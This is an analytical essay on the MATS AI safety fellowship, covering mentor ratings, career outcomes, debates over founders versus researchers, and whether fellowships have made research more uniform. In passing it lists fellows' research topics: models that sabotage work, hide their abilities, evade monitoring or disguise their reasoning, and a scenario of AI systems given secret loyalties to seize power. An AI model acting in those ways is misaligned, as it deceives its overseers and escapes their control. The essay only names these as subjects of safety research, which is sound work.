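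Neither side had evidence about how fast fellows learn research taste. The later self-ratings give Leventov some support. On the research taste scale, 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck, and 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue a fruitful direction alone. The average gain was 1.35 points, less than half the gap between those two levels.

A fellow can learn what a mentor thinks about AI in a few conversations. One former fellow told MATS that the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. Learning to tell when the mentor is wrong probably takes much longer, so a fellow whose fellowship ends before then may leave unable to test the mentor's conclusions.

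### Do fellows know why the work matters?

By 2025 the complaint was that many fellows had not even picked up the conclusions. That November, a critic replying to Kidd claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might be an *existential risk*, or a threat to humanity's survival. The critic granted that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than earlier ones, but thought they would contribute less to AI safety.

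The critic mentioned hiring for Lightcone Infrastructure and having just published *Paranoia: A Beginner's Guide*. Both details suggest the critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. If so, he had many chances to meet fellows, because MATS has held cohorts at Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where Lightcone's team works. But the critic's figure of half was an impression, and he didn't say how many fellows he had talked to or how he had judged their answers.

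In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said the claim was incorrect in his experience, but he agreed that fellows' priorities had changed. He would bet that the average fellow now spent much more time on machine learning experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this was good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but they drew less interest than seminars.

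Kidd added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic agreed that they often could, but was still very worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about the danger. By then they were arguing more about motives than knowledge. An experienced mentor can explain a threat model in an afternoon but may not be able to make someone care about it.

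Someone who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought the critic was "somewhat" right. A few people in the later cohort seemed unconcerned about existential risk or had apparently never thought about it, but most were very concerned. This supports the critic's general worry but not the figure of half. The research plans also count against that figure, at least for winter 2023–24, when the median fellow got three-quarters of the marks for the threat model. However, fellows could get help with their plans, and that cohort was nearly two years before the dispute.

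Someone in the thread suggested testing people, without internet access, on basic alignment questions such as why training an AI system to earn rewards might lead it to seek power. MATS could give this test on the first and last days. If the fellows did badly both times, MATS would know that it was admitting people without this knowledge and then failing to teach it to them.

Another comment offered a simple explanation for any decline. The first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and as MATS grew, it ran out of them. That would be a selection effect, but newcomers who arrive knowing less have more to learn. If they still can't explain the risk after twelve weeks, they have learned surprisingly little about it from their mentors, seminars and research plans.

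### Mentors' ratings

Kidd also told the critic that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The critic guessed that this was because MATS had added mentors who wanted little besides machine learning skill, and Kidd thought this was basically correct.

The ratings MATS has since published look nearly flat. Mentors rate fellows on skill in their field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment", or commitment to the programme's aims. The averages in the table come from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The last column, explained below, comes from MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*

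| Cohort | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% |

When Kidd wrote, the latest average rating was slightly lower than the one from a year before. He could still have been right about technical ability if ratings for safety knowledge or mission alignment had fallen, but that would support the critic's case. The analysis doesn't give the separate averages for the four qualities that would show whether this happened. Comparisons between cohorts are also shaky because the mentors change, and a mentor who has worked with several strong fellows may expect more of the next one.

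The last column shows how far the four ratings move together. It gives the share of the variation between fellows that is explained by the single combined score that best captures their differences. That share would be 25% if the four ratings were unrelated and varied equally, and 100% if they always moved together. The actual figures, 60% to 69%, correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings, assuming every pair is about equally related. According to the analysis, mentors are mostly rating one thing, overall quality, because of a "halo effect", in which a good impression of one quality improves the ratings for the others.

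The scores probably reflect a halo effect, but the figures would look much the same if the qualities are actually related. Fellows who care more about the mission may work harder and so become better researchers. Either way, the mission alignment score is a poor measure of what fellows believe, because a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments tends to rate the fellow's commitment highly too.

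The ratings also can't show change, since the analysis includes only one score per fellow for each quality, and none from before the fellowship. When MATS asked mentors a similar question in summer 2023, they rated their fellows' commitment to good outcomes from AI at 8.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.0 for technical skill. A fellow whom the mentor had persuaded in July would get the same score as one who had been convinced for years.

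## How do fellowships shape status and careers?

A mentor's opinion of a fellow matters again when the fellow looks for a job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on praise from a colleague they trust, and that they learn more from this than from degrees, interviews or even papers. They give a professor's letter much less weight, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

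MATS calls a useful reference *calibrated*, meaning that the employer knows how the referee judges people. An employer learns a lot when a mentor who has supervised 40 fellows says that one of them was in the top three. A newer mentor may admire a fellow just as much, but the employer can't tell how much the praise means. A fellow's prospects therefore depend partly on the mentor's standing, which gives fellows a reason to prefer a famous mentor even when someone less well known would teach them more.

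Employers are this careful because they are short of people who can supervise. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd said that a growing organization has to ask whether a new hire is worth the extra management. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them. Such an employer wants someone who needs little help, and a mentor who has watched a fellow work for three months is one of the few people who can say how much help that fellow needs.

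### Streams, extensions and desks

Fellows can see some of how the field ranks them long before anyone writes them a reference. For the winter 2026 cohort, applicants to Neel Nanda's stream spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task. About 32 of them would go on to five weeks of paid online training, and about eight of those to the research phase in Berkeley, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*. Nanda says in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open* that even among people who did only the training in an earlier round, five found other MATS mentors as a result. Those mentors may have trusted Nanda's judgement or liked what the trainees had learned in a month.

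The extension is a weaker sign of rank, because most fellows get one. MATS offers it to fellows who show promise as independent researchers, based on the mentor's evaluation and the proposed research. About 80% of applicants get one, according to MATS. In the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that 75% of all fellows in the latest cohort had received an extension, so there might not be much pressure to compete for one. He doesn't seem to have answered a question about what percentage had applied, but if the 80% figure held for that cohort, more than 90% must have. An employer would then learn little from seeing that a fellow got an extension, but might well notice if a fellow didn't.

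A desk in the right office is harder to get. Kidd's essay describes Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley, and LISA in London, as places where grantmakers and the field's "tastemakers" spend time. Kidd himself attended a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, and thinks he would otherwise have struggled to make the connections and good impressions that helped MATS grow. One former fellow told MATS that the programme had led to membership of the LISA office, through which they made friends in various organizations who pass on news. Another found MATS slightly negative overall, because it left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and they became less involved.

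Fellows also learn which employers count as a success. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI first among employers, followed by the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profits. One commenter on Kidd's essay named "passing the Anthropic recruiting funnel" as one of the field's status ladders, alongside writing for the forum LessWrong. Another thought AI companies had largely captured prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. They employ most of the field's best people, their work obviously matters, and machine learning researchers with no interest in safety want to work there too. A fellow could learn this ranking during three months in Berkeley even if no mentor mentioned it.

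### Do researchers outrank founders?

In his November 2025 essay, Kidd argued that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to founders and *field-builders*, the people who recruit, train and organize others. He thought this was driving away people who would otherwise start organizations. Kidd is a field-builder and counts himself as a founder, which he called an obvious conflict of interest. He also described the essay as "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like.

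Kidd's main argument, based on growth rates, is that the field needs more people who can create places for newcomers to work. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from fellows by 1.8, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 1.25. At those rates, applications from fellows would grow about tenfold in four years, while the number of working researchers would grow about two and a half times.

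He blamed the status gap partly on history. AI safety grew out of effective altruism and rationalism (a movement that promotes clearer reasoning), whose founders were mostly academics and technology workers. Rationalists admire "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than "king power", such as recruiting many researchers. Kidd added that research jobs tend to bring better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, and that the AI safety founders interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always do research as well. Grantmakers had also held back young organizations that wanted to grow quickly.

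Nanda replied that founding an organization already brings a lot of status once it seems to be going well. He generally advises people to get some experience in the field first, because a founder constantly has to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd pointed out that Nanda himself had written relatively few papers and done little mentoring when MATS first approached him, and said he would make that bet again. It was clearly a good bet, but a new mentor has the support of a programme's staff, which a new founder usually lacks.

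Oliver Habryka disputed the argument about growth. He argued that as a field attracts more money and prestige, more people learn to imitate what its selectors look for, and those it turns away may try to lower its standards. Companies can also learn from the market when they are wrong, whereas a safety organization needs founders who understand the problem well enough to notice their own mistakes. He expected young founders without that understanding to end up selling AI companies training environments that are only vaguely related to safety. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more.

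Other commenters agreed with Kidd. One field-builder knew several very competent people who had given up on AI safety, partly because of how the field treats anyone in "operations". This person wrote that the field is happy for researchers to choose a project because it is interesting or prestigious, but expects builders to be committed enough to work without either reward. A commenter who helps run Redwood Research thought people undervalue work like MATS's, which makes MATS a less prestigious employer and gives it trouble hiring.

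These comments support Kidd's view of field-builders better than his view of founders. His list of successful founders includes Beth Barnes, Dan Hendrycks and Marius Hobbhahn, who are all well known. He would say that people admire them for their research, and he may be right, but neither he nor his critics measured anybody's status. One could ask fellows to rank a set of equally paid jobs at the start and end of a programme. If field-building jobs fell in the ranking, the fellowship would be helping to create the status gap that Kidd complains about.

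MATS has since tried to narrow the gap with a track for founders and field-builders, where people who run organizations mentor the fellows. MATS also tells applicants on its homepage that the field's bottleneck is "increasingly organizational".

### Where do former fellows work?

MATS's homepage says that 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security. When MATS advertised the winter 2026 cohort earlier, it applied this figure only to people who had finished before 2025. The earlier wording is safer, because many people from recent cohorts are still in the program's extension and haven't had to find a job yet.

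In the 2024 survey of MATS's first four cohorts, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers, according to MATS. Some of this work was precarious. An independent researcher might have a generous grant or be living on savings. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to.

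Fewer than half of the former fellows replied to that survey. The true share working on alignment could therefore have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was probably below the survey's 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to reply.

It is also hard to say where safety work ends. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on *capabilities*, or making AI systems more powerful. MATS published the job descriptions of three former fellows who chose this answer, and one description was "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge amount of text.) Someone else with the same job could reasonably have chosen alignment.

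Kidd has estimated that about 2% of former fellows work on capabilities at leading AI companies, while 22% do safety work at for-profit companies of all kinds. He acknowledged that some people think safety work at companies mainly makes the companies look responsible, though he disagrees on the whole. Excluding the 22% on those grounds would lower the share of former fellows counted as working in AI safety from 80% to 58%.

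Christopher Clay, an outsider, avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by going through LinkedIn profiles. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and also put the share working in AI safety at about 80%. Two readers were surprised by the high share and asked how he had defined AI safety. He replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit", so the agreement with MATS's figure is weak evidence. He also estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, which is more than Kidd's 2% for MATS, though the two estimates cover different programmes and jobs.

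Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable, because he only had to check whether a profile listed a second fellowship. He found that 72 people, or 11.1%, had done another fellowship after the one he was studying. The table shows the five largest programmes. Pivotal is another research fellowship, and Talos focuses on placing people in jobs.

| Programme | People counted | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
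|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

More than twice as many MATS fellows did another fellowship before MATS as after it, and the reverse was true for ERA. The ERA result surprised Clay, who considers ERA about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. He also warned that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. The table is therefore probably missing some earlier fellowships, which people leave out because they know how others rank them.

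The true share who go on to a second fellowship is probably above 11%, since some of the people Clay counted were still doing their first. He thought the repetition looked inefficient, because all nine programmes are supposed to lead fairly directly to a job. A commenter was less worried, arguing that if a fellowship pays someone to change careers with a mentor's help, some people will need three months and others six. Both could be right, because a second fellowship might give someone a mentor with a different agenda or just fill the time until they get a job offer.

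### What do former fellows credit?

In MATS's late 2025 survey, former fellows named skill slightly more often than any other benefit. MATS's own analysis ranks networks and credentials first, but only by adding together mentions of the résumé, connections and references. Those mentions total 75, and as few as 30 people could have made them all by choosing more than one answer.

The survey was voluntary, and the author warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful. The listed answers total only 126 from 123 respondents, so many people may have skipped the question. Still, skill also came first in the 2024 survey. Asked how MATS had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% mentioned skill and 38% mentioned credentials an employer would recognize.

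Employers told MATS that a trusted reference matters most, but only 21 people credited one. Employers use references mainly to judge how skilled a candidate is, and candidates rarely hear what the referee said. Former fellows can therefore only guess why they were hired, and may credit the skills they know they gained instead.

Fellowships may not be what brings most people into the field, and may have more influence on where people end up within it. In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS, which had run few cohorts by then. Coefficient Giving was partly evaluating its own grants, but that probably doesn't explain the low figure for MATS, which it also funded.

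### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types, based on 31 interviews with senior people at AI safety organizations in 2024. *Connectors* turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. Kidd's examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control. *Iterators* advance an existing agenda by designing and running experiments quickly, as Ethan Perez and Nanda do. *Amplifiers* know enough about research to be useful to a team, but mainly help other people get more done, for example as managers.

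Employers mostly want Iterators. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hardly anyone hires Connectors, because a good one is already well known and probably runs an organization. John Teichman, who conducted the 2025 interviews for MATS, said that most organizations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates. So even an organization with ten researchers may have no job for someone who wants to pursue a rival idea instead of extending the founder's.

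This gives fellows a practical reason to work on a mentor's agenda. Twelve weeks of experiments on an established question can produce a paper and a good reference, while the same time spent on a fellow's own idea may produce neither, even if the idea is promising. The interviews probably understate the need for Connectors, though, since MATS talked mostly to existing organizations, which have little reason to want a competitor with a better agenda.

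Many employers expect the balance to change as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that write whole features on their own. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could spot badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

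Kidd instead thought that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought after within a year or two, because once AI has made technical skill less scarce, a shortage of people who can manage staff and AI systems will limit research more. He said organizations with 10 to 30 staff already wanted Amplifiers most, since few good managers also have research experience. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, though he thought the three types were still sound. Habryka doubts that the types capture much that matters.

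If either forecast is right, fellowships could be training people for jobs that will soon be scarce. The median MATS fellow is 27, and about a fifth of fellows don't yet have a bachelor's degree, so many are looking for the junior work that employers expect to need less. They would do better to develop research taste, but employers say this is the hardest skill to find. Employers also told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a fellow can do good work without close supervision. Some wanted more time to assess candidates, while others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave less time for research.

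### Is a job at an AI company a success?

People in the field disagree about whether its most prestigious employers make AI safer. One commenter on Kidd's essay helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest influence was on a participant who began with little interest in AI safety and eventually decided to work on it. A few months later, that participant took a job making OpenAI's models more capable, and was still doing it years afterwards. Kidd replied that OpenAI had not been a "pariah" in AI safety at the time, and that companies former MATS fellows join today might become pariahs later.

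In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka argued that sending safety researchers to the leading AI companies had already done harm, because it pressured many people to understate the risks from AI. Kidd answered that Anthropic's safety work had some value and that he would like more people to do it. Another commenter said a sceptic might see MATS as a programme that mainly recruits and trains people for AI companies, and might question why scarce safety funding should be spent on making hiring easier for such wealthy employers.

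## Have fellowships made AI safety research more uniform?

Fellows who want jobs at the same few employers have a reason to do similar research. Several critics worry about *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of a field's research, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Researchers might be working on fewer topics, using fewer methods, or framing the problem in fewer ways, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, ten fellows could study ten topics, from pathogens to fraud, all by giving a language model test questions and scoring the answers. Fellows could also use methods as different as proofs, interviews and experiments while all assuming that the main danger is an AI system that deceives its overseers.

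### What the critics claim

The broadest complaint appears in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025. It describes how people worried about advanced AI turned away from universities and slow journals and built their own, faster system for training researchers, funding them and publishing their work. Many of the system's members live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, know one another socially, and depend on a small circle of donors, who also fund MATS. The article argues that people in this setting may mistake groupthink for truth and that research gathers in a few small clusters, so the complaint covers both framings and topics. It relies on interviews and examples and doesn't count what people work on. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of these donors.

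One of the article's examples, which is only about framing, quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming with the failures of ape language research about 50 years ago. A small, overlapping group of people wrote most of the papers that report "rogue" behaviour in AI systems, and the 2025 paper warns that researchers who already expect such behaviour may be too quick to see it. It treats the danger as serious and calls for stricter evidence.

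Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was an early MATS mentor, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them, according to Transformer. Fellowships might have passed those views on to newcomers, but he doesn't say so in the quoted passage.

Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text, complain that the many new trainees in mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep rediscovering published techniques. A field like this has fewer distinct methods than it seems to, because the same method appears in papers under two names. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, AI safety researchers outside universities tend to say they don't publish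 in the usual places because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, because they don't know how to write machine learning papers, or because they are too busy.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's paper *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes pressure in the other direction, where newcomers who need supervisors draw academics into the subject. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they wrote. If they are right, a popular topic can spread to people who never applied to a fellowship.

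Akash, the AI policy researcher who thought MATS had too few governance fellows, suggested in the comments on MATS's report on winter 2023–24 that the programme was changing more slowly than the field. For example, Paul Christiano had joined the US government's AI safety institute, and MIRI had moved towards technical governance. On this view, MATS was preserving an older mix of topics.

Simon Lermen, a fellow in summer 2023 and summer 2025, made nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote that MATS doesn't seem to have a real research direction, and wondered whether it would do better with a strong researcher in charge. He guessed that someone as opinionated as Nate Soares would remove 80% of the mentors and cut the programme to 10 or 20 people. Lermen wasn't sure this would work, and said it could go badly if the leader put everything into the wrong direction.

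Two people who replied to Lermen were more worried about narrowness. One compared the mentors in MATS's recent "agency" track with those of an early cohort, probably winter 2022–23. The early cohort had six mentors working on what agency is and how it works, out of a much smaller total. The recent track kept the name and had five mentors, but by this person's count only two of them worked on that question. The others studied AI agents as products or the welfare of AI systems. The commenter called the change a "streetlighting effect", after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

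The other commenter had been critical of MATS during winter 2023–24, when between a third and a half of its projects were in mechanistic interpretability. This commenter thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that subject on the word of a few senior researchers. MATS then moved away from the subject, and the commenter's opinion of the program rose a fair amount.

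### Why variety can help

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best way for a research community to divide its effort can differ from the division that results when each member chooses alone. Suppose ten researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, and only one of the agendas can work. If *n* researchers work on A, its chance of success is 0.6 × *n*/(*n* + 1). For B, the chance is 0.3 × *n*/(*n* + 1). The first researcher on either agenda raises its chance of success far more than the tenth does.

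| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| 9 | 1 | 54% | 15% | 69% |
| 6 | 4 | 51% | 24% | 75% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 27% | 27% |

Agenda A is better than B for any given number of people, so ten people who each ask which agenda is more promising will all choose A. But moving one of them to B raises the community's chance of success from 55% to 69%, and the best split is six and four. The field can therefore put too many people on A even if everyone judges its merits correctly.

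Kitcher also argued that ambition can help. If ten people work on A, which has a 55% chance of success, and would share the credit equally, each can expect 5.5% of the credit on average. Someone who moves to B alone has a 15% chance of taking all the credit. A fellowship could weaken this incentive, because a fellow who leaves a mentor's agenda may also lose the mentor's help and a trusted reference.

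Kevin Zollman added communication to the problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and later work. In his simulations, researchers choose between methods, see their own results and their neighbours', and drop a method that seems to be doing badly. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the community settles on a method faster but is more likely to choose the worse one. A few unlucky early results can lead everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better.

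Groups that pool their results can be more likely to all abandon a better method. Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 50%, and three groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their 30 results and give up on the new method when it succeeds less than half the time, there is about a 10% chance that all three abandon it. If each group instead applies that rule to its own ten results, the chance that all three abandon it is about 0.5%. In roughly two cases out of five, at least one of the separate groups goes back to the worse method, but at least one group nearly always keeps the better one.

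Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. About three decades later, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they often do. A fellowship cohort resembles Zollman's well-connected communities. Fellows live together, hear the same speakers and learn over dinner which projects other people consider hopeless. This prevents a lot of wasted effort, but it could also lead fellows to abandon a good idea.

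Researchers disagree about how much the danger matters. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that Zollman's effect appears only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the community is small and the better method is hard to recognize. When the better method is easy to recognize, sharing everything works well. Much of AI safety probably meets the narrow conditions, because researchers can seldom check whether an agenda would work on systems far more capable than today's.

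### When agreement is better

The case for variety in Kitcher's example depends on the first few researchers being the most useful. If neither agenda could succeed with fewer than eight people, splitting the ten researchers six and four would have no chance of success, while putting them all on A would still give a 55% chance. This is the best argument for Lermen's imagined programme with one leader and 20 fellows. Some work needs a large team, and a programme that gives each fellow a separate twelve-week project may never assemble one.

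Agreement also helps researchers compare results. For this reason, Delbrück's phage treaty had phage researchers use the same materials, but it left them free to disagree about what a gene was. AI safety researchers could similarly share a set of test models while pursuing different agendas.

Commenters replying to Lermen also disagreed about whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. One thought most senior researchers had more good ideas than they could execute, so fellows should mainly be able to run experiments. Another thought good ideas were scarce because few seemed likely to solve alignment. A third pointed out that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and that fellows who understand the problem might see beyond a set of projects that all rest on similar beliefs. The field loses little by concentrating on the existing agendas if they are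 good, but if they share a mistaken assumption, adding researchers or topics that depend on it will not help.

### Measuring variety at MATS

One way to measure variety is the *effective number* of tracks. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of fellows in one track, p₂ the share in the next, and so on. Four tracks with a quarter of the fellows each have an effective number of 4. If one track has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the sum of squares is 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9.

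In winter 2024–25 the five tracks ranged from 24 fellows in oversight and control to 8 in governance. The squares of the tracks' shares of fellows add up to 0.228, so the effective number of tracks is 4.4. In summer 2025 the fellows presented 71 posters, which MATS (2025) sorted under six headings. There were 21 in oversight and control, 14 in evaluations, 11 in interpretability, 9 in agency, and 8 each in governance and security. The effective number of headings is 5.2.

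MATS published less about the two earlier cohorts. In summer 2023, about a third of projects involved evaluations and demonstrations, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the presentations featured some kind of interpretability, including 37% that featured mechanistic interpretability. The table gives the range of possible effective numbers for each of these cohorts, assuming five tracks with no overlap.

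| Cohort | What the shares describe | Interpretability's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects | At least 20% | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | 52% | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | Posters | 15% | 5.2 |

By this measure, MATS became more varied after winter 2023–24. Even if the other 48% of that winter's presentations had been spread as evenly as possible, the figure would have been well below the next winter's. Interpretability fell from about half of the presentations to less than a sixth of the posters in a year and a half, a change MATS had planned.

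Mentor selection seems to have narrowed the mix only slightly. In winter 2024–25, the effective number was 4.8 among mentor applicants and 4.7 among the mentors MATS accepted. It fell to 4.4 among fellows because some tracks had more fellows per mentor than others.

The rise to 5.2 in summer 2025 comes from the new security heading. The effective number is 4.4 without the security posters, the same as the previous winter, and 4.6 if one counts them as governance. MATS had added a subject, but the spread across the old ones had barely changed.

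### Changing categories

MATS has changed its tracks so often that comparisons over longer periods are unreliable. Its page on the summer 2025 cohort describes five tracks, while the poster list for the same cohort has six. MATS lists the tracks open to summer 2026 applicants as Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, and Compute Infrastructure. MATS (2026) then announced two more for the autumn, one for biosecurity and one for founding and field-building. For winter 2026, MATS reports a total of 87 fellows but does not give the number in each track.

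The MATS empirical track now combines control, interpretability, oversight and evaluations. Grouping the summer 2025 posters the same way puts 46 of the 71 in one category and lowers the effective number of categories from 5.2 to 2.2. Someone could therefore make the same research look varied or uniform by choosing narrower or broader categories.

In the winter 2027 list in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, 17 of the 56 streams appear in more than one track. Splitting each of these evenly between its tracks gives an effective number of 3.4 out of seven. Leaving out the two new subjects and treating strategy as part of governance gives 2.3, close to the 2.2 for summer 2025. This comparison is rough, because a stream can have one fellow or ten. But it again suggests that MATS has become broader by adding subjects, while the older ones remain in much the same proportions.

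Biosecurity is a new topic for MATS, but many biosecurity fellows will probably use familiar methods, since seven of the nine biosecurity streams are also in the empirical track, which MATS describes as hands-on research using machine learning experiments. In all, 34 of the 56 streams are at least partly empirical.

### Beneath the track names

The summer 2025 posters suggest that projects in different tracks can overlap. At least six of them, under three different headings, are about whether people can rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One in interpretability is about finding the sentences that matter most to the answer, one in evaluations is about how training pressure affects what the reasoning reveals, and one in oversight and control is about whether models can disguise their reasoning on purpose. In the effective number, the three headings count as separate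 subjects.

Methods are fairly uniform. By a rough count of the summaries in MATS's list, at least three-quarters of the posters describe either experiments on AI models or tools for running them. Most of the rest are mathematical theory or policy analysis. Model organisms appear in the agency, interpretability, and oversight and control sections. No similar list exists for the earliest cohorts, but MATS began as a theory programme, so experiments have become more common.

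The problem framings vary more than the methods. At least a dozen posters are about models that might sabotage work, hide their abilities or evade monitoring, the framing that worried the critics of scheming research. But Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which the danger is the head of a leading AI company, who gives its systems secret loyalties and uses them to seize power. Felix Choussat argued that falling training costs will put offensive weapons technology within reach of many more groups. Gideon Futerman described how humanity could permanently lose control even if people could still switch every AI system off.

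These three were all in governance, which had 8 of the 71 posters. Fellows in other areas could read them without changing their own work. A programme's posters can show several framings even if most of its members share one, and nobody has asked a whole cohort which framing they hold. Applicants' rankings of AI risks are the closest available evidence, but MATS scored those against a single reference order.

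### The field as a whole

Evidence from MATS alone is not enough to show that the whole field has become more uniform. GovAI and ERA put much more of their effort into governance than MATS does, and PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines. If each programme specialized completely, each would look uniform, but the field could still be varied.

The most detailed record of the field is a database from July 2026 that lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as new organizations, grants and important papers. Its compiler sorted the events into families. Foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy and the theory of agents, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The database also lists 24 new organizations for 2024, more than for any other year. Many are small and specialized, such as those that sell interpretability tools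 or monitor models' written reasoning.

The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly they searched, since they covered recent years in far more detail than early ones. The period from 2005 to 2013 has only nine events, so the 67% represents six of them, and two more early grants or conferences would have changed it noticeably. The closer search may also have contributed to the record number of new organizations in 2024, but the compiler searched 2025 closely too and found only seven, which suggests that 2024 really was unusual.

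Taken at face value, the figures show that technical work replaced foundations and strategy as the dominant family. Its share of events in 2024–2026 was slightly smaller than the share foundations and strategy had at the start, so there is no clear sign that the field has become more concentrated. The people and institutions involved have become more varied. Researchers accounted for 56% of the early events, but in the latest period researchers, industry and governments each accounted for roughly a quarter.

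Foundational work has become less prominent. Events in agent foundations became rare after 2021, though papers on the subject continue to appear. Foundational work also lost institutions for reasons that had little to do with fellowships. In 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy.

### Other causes

AI safety researchers began turning to experiments before MATS started. In the database, interpretability and control first appear as separate lines of work in 2020 and 2021, when researchers were coming to expect that powerful AI would develop from large neural networks. They could run experiments on such networks. MATS took up experiments later, so at first it was following the field. One of Lermen's critics made a similar point about more recent years, saying that mentors increasingly want to do empirical research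 and that MATS affects this only through its choice of mentors.

Mechanistic interpretability also grew too fast for MATS to be the main direct cause. The compiler's search found 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025. By summer 2025 interpretability was a shrinking share of MATS, and that summer's whole cohort produced 11 posters on it. Former fellows wrote some of the other papers, and people may have learned the subject from mentors' public teaching, but most of the growth must have come from outside the programme.

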